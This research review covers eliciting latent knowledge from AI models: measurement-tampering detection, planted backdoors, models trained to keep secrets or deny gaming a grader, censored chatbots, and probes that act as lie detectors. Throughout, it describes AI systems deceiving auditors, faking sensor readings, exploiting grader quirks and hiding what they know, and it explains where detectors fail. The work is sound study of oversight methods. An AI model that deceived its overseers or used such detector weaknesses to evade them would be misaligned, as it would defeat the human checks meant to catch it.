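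The first method is the most interesting for ELK. Mixed measurements usually mean that somebody tampered with the sensors and partly failed. The probe learns from these failed attempts, and the researchers hope that it will also recognize successful ones. The training data doesn't ensure this, because a probe that detected only whether the sensors would disagree would fit the data perfectly and miss every fake positive, where the sensors agree. The score of 0.93 is therefore evidence that the network represented successful tampering somewhat as it represented failed tampering. The scores were also similar on programs built from hard templates that the researchers had kept out of training.

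Other checks are less encouraging. When the researchers replaced Python's keywords and other common words with random letters, the detectors worked about as well as before. They take this as a hint that the network was mostly exploiting patterns in the generated programs rather than its knowledge of code. They also excluded from the test any program where the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have been positive even without the diamond, which was half of the data they generated. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a detector registers the diamond or the tampering, although either would be enough for deciding whether to reward an AI.

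A detector needs a threshold score below which it rejects a plan. Roger and colleagues estimated this threshold from the unlabelled scores, aiming to let through 5% of the fakes. The two best probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%. That is good for a method without labels, but if a planner found 100 independent plans that fooled every sensor, the better-scoring probe, at 3.8%, would have a 98% chance of passing at least one. The experiment involved no such search, because the tampering came from fixed templates.

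### Where failed tampering leaves no trace

Results were worse on the benchmark's three other datasets. One consists of stories in which an AI has to earn a certain profit but may deceive the auditor instead. Probing for evidence of tampering did best there but was far from perfect, and probes fitted to the trusted stories tended to rank fake successes above real ones. On a dataset about edited texts, probing for evidence of tampering beat the simple baselines but fell well short of a probe trained on the true labels. On a dataset of faulty functions that pass all their tests, no method beat the simplest baselines.

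Roger and colleagues don't know why the last two were so hard, but they note that neither contains strong evidence of failed tampering. A function that fails one test of five, for example, may just be wrong. This matters because the traces that botched attempts may leave are one of two reasons to think that tampering is easier to detect than hidden knowledge in general. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, by the same group, gives both reasons. The second is that when sensors agree because someone faked them, the agreement has a different cause from usual. ARC's anomaly detection relies on this second idea. The group concedes in the post that no technique would succeed without some assumption about how networks work inside.

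The benchmark aims for a weaker standard than ARC's worst-case one. Roger and colleagues say that detecting tampering would solve "average-case narrow ELK" in nearly all cases, provided that people can measure the outcome reliably when nobody interferes. A vault with good cameras might meet that condition, but it's harder to see what sensors could measure whether a research plan is any good.

Later work addresses the problem of labels that fit more than one rule. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to learn several rules that agree on the labelled data but disagree on some of the unlabelled data. On the tampering benchmark, this method was competitive with earlier ones even though it didn't use the untrusted measurements. It resembles ARC's advice to train many different reporters, and the owner must likewise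 either pick a rule or take every alarm seriously.

All of this assumes that the trusted set is clean. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests the assumption in a related setting, image classifiers with a planted backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a chosen wrong answer. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, one detector's AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878. A different trigger in the trusted set had almost no effect. The paper concludes that the method tolerates realistic levels of impurity. But the vault's owner seems more likely to face the harmful kind, where the same trick appears in both the trusted set and the test episodes, because a trick the owner overlooks in an easy episode is probably one they would overlook again.

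### Facts that models learn to withhold

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained chat models to act on a fact while refusing to state it, whereas the network in the Python vault had no incentive to hide anything. "Taboo" models give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never write it. Another model follows an encoded instruction in its prompt but won't reveal what the instruction says. A third kind answers as if the user were a woman, or in another version a man, but denies knowing the user's gender.

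A smaller language model then acted as the auditor and tried to guess the secret from the output of various tools. Some used only text, and the most successful had the secret-keeping model continue a reply, or a user's message, that the auditor had begun. Others used the secret-keeping model's activations. The *logit lens* converts the activations at a middle layer into the words the model would favour if it stopped there. *Sparse autoencoders* break the activations into many features, most of them inactive at any moment, which people or other models can then describe.

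When the auditor asked for the secret directly, the two methods that had the model continue a text succeeded more than 90% of the time on the user's gender and scored above 90% on the encoded instruction. The latter score measures how similar the best of five guesses was to the instruction. Reading the activations also helped in both cases, but less. On Taboo, nearly every method failed. The same readings from a model without the secret generally didn't help the auditor, so the tools were detecting something training had added.

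Cywiński and colleagues explain the weaker results from activations this way: a model can refuse a question without representing the secret in its activations, which leaves nothing there to read. This should be less of a problem for the SmartVault's predictor, which needs information about a doctored camera to forecast the video, but it could still arise for facts that don't affect the forecast.

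In an earlier draft, the white-box methods (those that read activations) had looked much better on Taboo. The researchers had trained those models without mixing in unrelated conversation, and the activations had become biased towards the secret. When they added at least ten times as much unrelated text, the methods became largely ineffective on direct questions. This is a concern for every experiment with planted knowledge, because planting a fact may make it unnaturally easy to find.

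Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, came closer to training a reporter. They used a model that had learned to exploit fictional quirks in how its answers were graded, and to deny doing so. For example, it inserted countries' populations into its answers because the grader supposedly rewarded this. Dietz and colleagues added a small set of extra weights that switch on only after the model has answered, and trained them to produce an honest review of the answer. The training examples covered many kinds of misbehaviour, including other ways of gaming a grader, but none involved the fictional quirks. A stronger model could label the examples because it saw the prompts that had encouraged the misbehaviour.

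With the extra weights, the model flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a quirk and cleared 95.3% of the clean ones. Without them, it flagged none of the exploiting answers. An ordinary copy of Llama, on which the test model was based, flagged only 46.1% of the same answers. A reporter that only predicted an outside reader's verdict should have scored closer to Llama, so the gap is fairly good evidence that this one had access to what the model itself knew. Some of the gap may come from tuning, since the researchers tried two to four wordings of the request for a review and reported the best. The quirks were also ones that anyone could understand once told about them.

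### Censorship that no experimenter planted

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied models that already concealed facts. Chinese developers train their models to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. Two models in the Qwen3 family often state falsehoods about these subjects but occasionally answer correctly, so they evidently have some of the facts. The researchers chose 90 test questions on 12 topics, favouring those that the larger model answered worst, and compiled more than 1,500 facts from the answers of an uncensored model, GPT-4.1 mini.

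They then compared ways to tell the censored models' false answers from their true ones. The table shows balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on true and false answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini judges the answer | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| The censored model judges it as another model's answer | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| The censored model says whether its own last answer was inaccurate | 75.3% | 34.4% |
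| Linear probe | 71.3% | 82.7% |

On the smaller model, the probe did about as well as the best prompt while using far fewer resources. It caught 68.7% of the false answers and flagged only 3.2% of the true ones. On the larger model, it did 15 points worse than the best prompt, catching 85.7% of the false answers but also flagging 43.0% of the true ones. An owner with no correct answers to check against wouldn't know which of these two probes they had.

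The probe was trained on 306 pairs in which the model gave the same statement twice, once when told to be accurate and once when told to be inaccurate. None of the pairs concerned Chinese politics, so it is impressive that the probe works at all on censored answers, though Casademunt and colleagues chose the wording and the layer partly by testing on ten other censored questions. They see the result as further evidence that the models represent the truth about what they censor. But in their example, the statement about blue whales is true under both instructions, so the probe may instead have learned to detect an intention to mislead. Such a probe would be useful against a lying chatbot, but it might not work on a predictor that correctly forecasts a doctored video, because the predictor isn't lying to anyone and may have no intention to mislead.

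Asking the censored models in the right way worked better than the probe on one model and as well on the other. This result doesn't carry over easily to ELK either. The censored models were presumably trained on some of the many accurate accounts of Tiananmen Square. Roger and colleagues expect that asking will fail when a model understands more than any human writer does. No text in its training data uses superhuman understanding to answer whether the diamond is there, so asking is likely to elicit what a human would think.

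Casademunt and colleagues also tried to make the models answer truthfully. They trained the smaller model on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, and the share of facts it got right over ten attempts rose from 26% to 73%. The new data didn't contain those facts, so they must have come from the model. Training on ordinary chat data also helped, which suggests that part of the effect came from weakening the censorship rather than from encouraging honesty. No method eliminated the falsehoods.

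### Which answer a model recognizes

A wrong answer can mean that a model is hiding the right one or that it doesn't know. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, tries to tell these apart with a method borrowed from criminal investigation. In the Concealed Information Test, an examiner presents a suspect with the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger response to the true one. Dingeto's version works on multiple-choice questions:

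1. Show the model a question and its options, and save the activations at the end of each option.
2. On questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, subtract the average vector for the wrong options from the vector for the right one. Average these differences to get a direction $w$.
3. On a new question, pick the option whose vector lies furthest along $w$.

In symbols, if $x_{q,j}$ is the vector for option $j$ of question $q$, $c$ is the correct option, $k$ is the number of options and $K$ is the set of questions used in step 2,

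$$w = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{q \in K}\Big(x_{q,c} - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq c} x_{q,j}\Big), \qquad \hat{c} = \arg\max_j\; w \cdot x_{q,j}$$

Dingeto instructed eight models from five families to give wrong answers to questions they could otherwise answer correctly. The method picked the right option 70 to 87% of the time, compared with 28 to 40% on questions the models couldn't answer correctly and 25% for guessing. It reached 93% and 90% on two models that other researchers had built to conceal knowledge. After Dingeto trained Google's Gemma 2 with a technique meant to remove hazardous knowledge, the method's accuracy fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions the model could never answer correctly.

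Deciding *whether* a model is hiding something was harder. On a Gemma model trained to give wrong answers, the method separated hidden answers from unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.718, compared with 0.645 for a detector that used only the model's outputs. The method also needed a copy of the model from before that training.

There is some evidence that the models use this direction, though Dingeto couldn't show that it was necessary. Adding it to a wrong option's activations made Gemma choose that option 18.9% of the time, against 0.5% for random directions. One control also showed a known problem with ordinary probes. On questions with only two options, an ordinary probe scored 0.985 by reading the model's false answer and reversing it. When Dingeto fitted the probe on honest answers and tested it on false ones, its accuracy fell to chance, while the new method kept working.

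Dingeto describes the method as free of any reference to labelled truths. This is slightly overstated, because someone has to know the right answers in step 2, though ten questions were enough to reach 82%. The larger difficulty for ELK is that the questions come from exams and quizzes. The right option is the one that informed people believe, so a direction for "what an examiner would accept" would produce the same scores. The result shows that a probe can often detect the answer a model represents as right when the model says something else, but not whether it would still do so where the experts were mistaken. Dingeto also limits the claim to models that nobody has trained to evade the test.

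### How much success on real models should count

A developer might answer that these objections set too high a standard, and that it hardly matters if a breaker can describe an imaginary network where probes fail, as long as the probes keep working on the networks people deploy. In the discussion of *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, one of the researchers behind the benchmark calls it "totally plausible" that very simple methods, such as asking the model and relying on training data that humans understand, will work even for quite powerful models. The researcher wants to prepare for the cases where they don't.

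This is a strong reply if the question is what to use now. Each of these experiments could have failed, and several parts of them did. The censored models are especially persuasive evidence because their developers weren't trying to create a test. Two of the prompting methods also worked on much larger models, raising DeepSeek-R1's honesty score from 15 to about 80 out of 100.

A high average can also be good enough for some uses. If a developer uses a detector to decide which actions to reward in training, a missed case does limited harm, and Roger and colleagues say they can tolerate some tampering as long as the detector helps reduce it over time. They are much less confident about single actions that could be catastrophic, because even a rare miss could let one through.

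However, more experiments of the same kind won't settle the question that ELK adds if informed people already believe the right answer to every test question. The Python vault and the fictional quirks are more informative because in those tests the sensors or the outside reader were wrong. Researchers can go further with *sandwiching*, in which a weak supervisor provides the labels and the result is scored against the answers of someone who knows better. A good score can rule out a reporter that imitates the weak supervisor, but not one that imitates the experts who did the scoring. In the cases that worry ARC, there are no better experts to consult.
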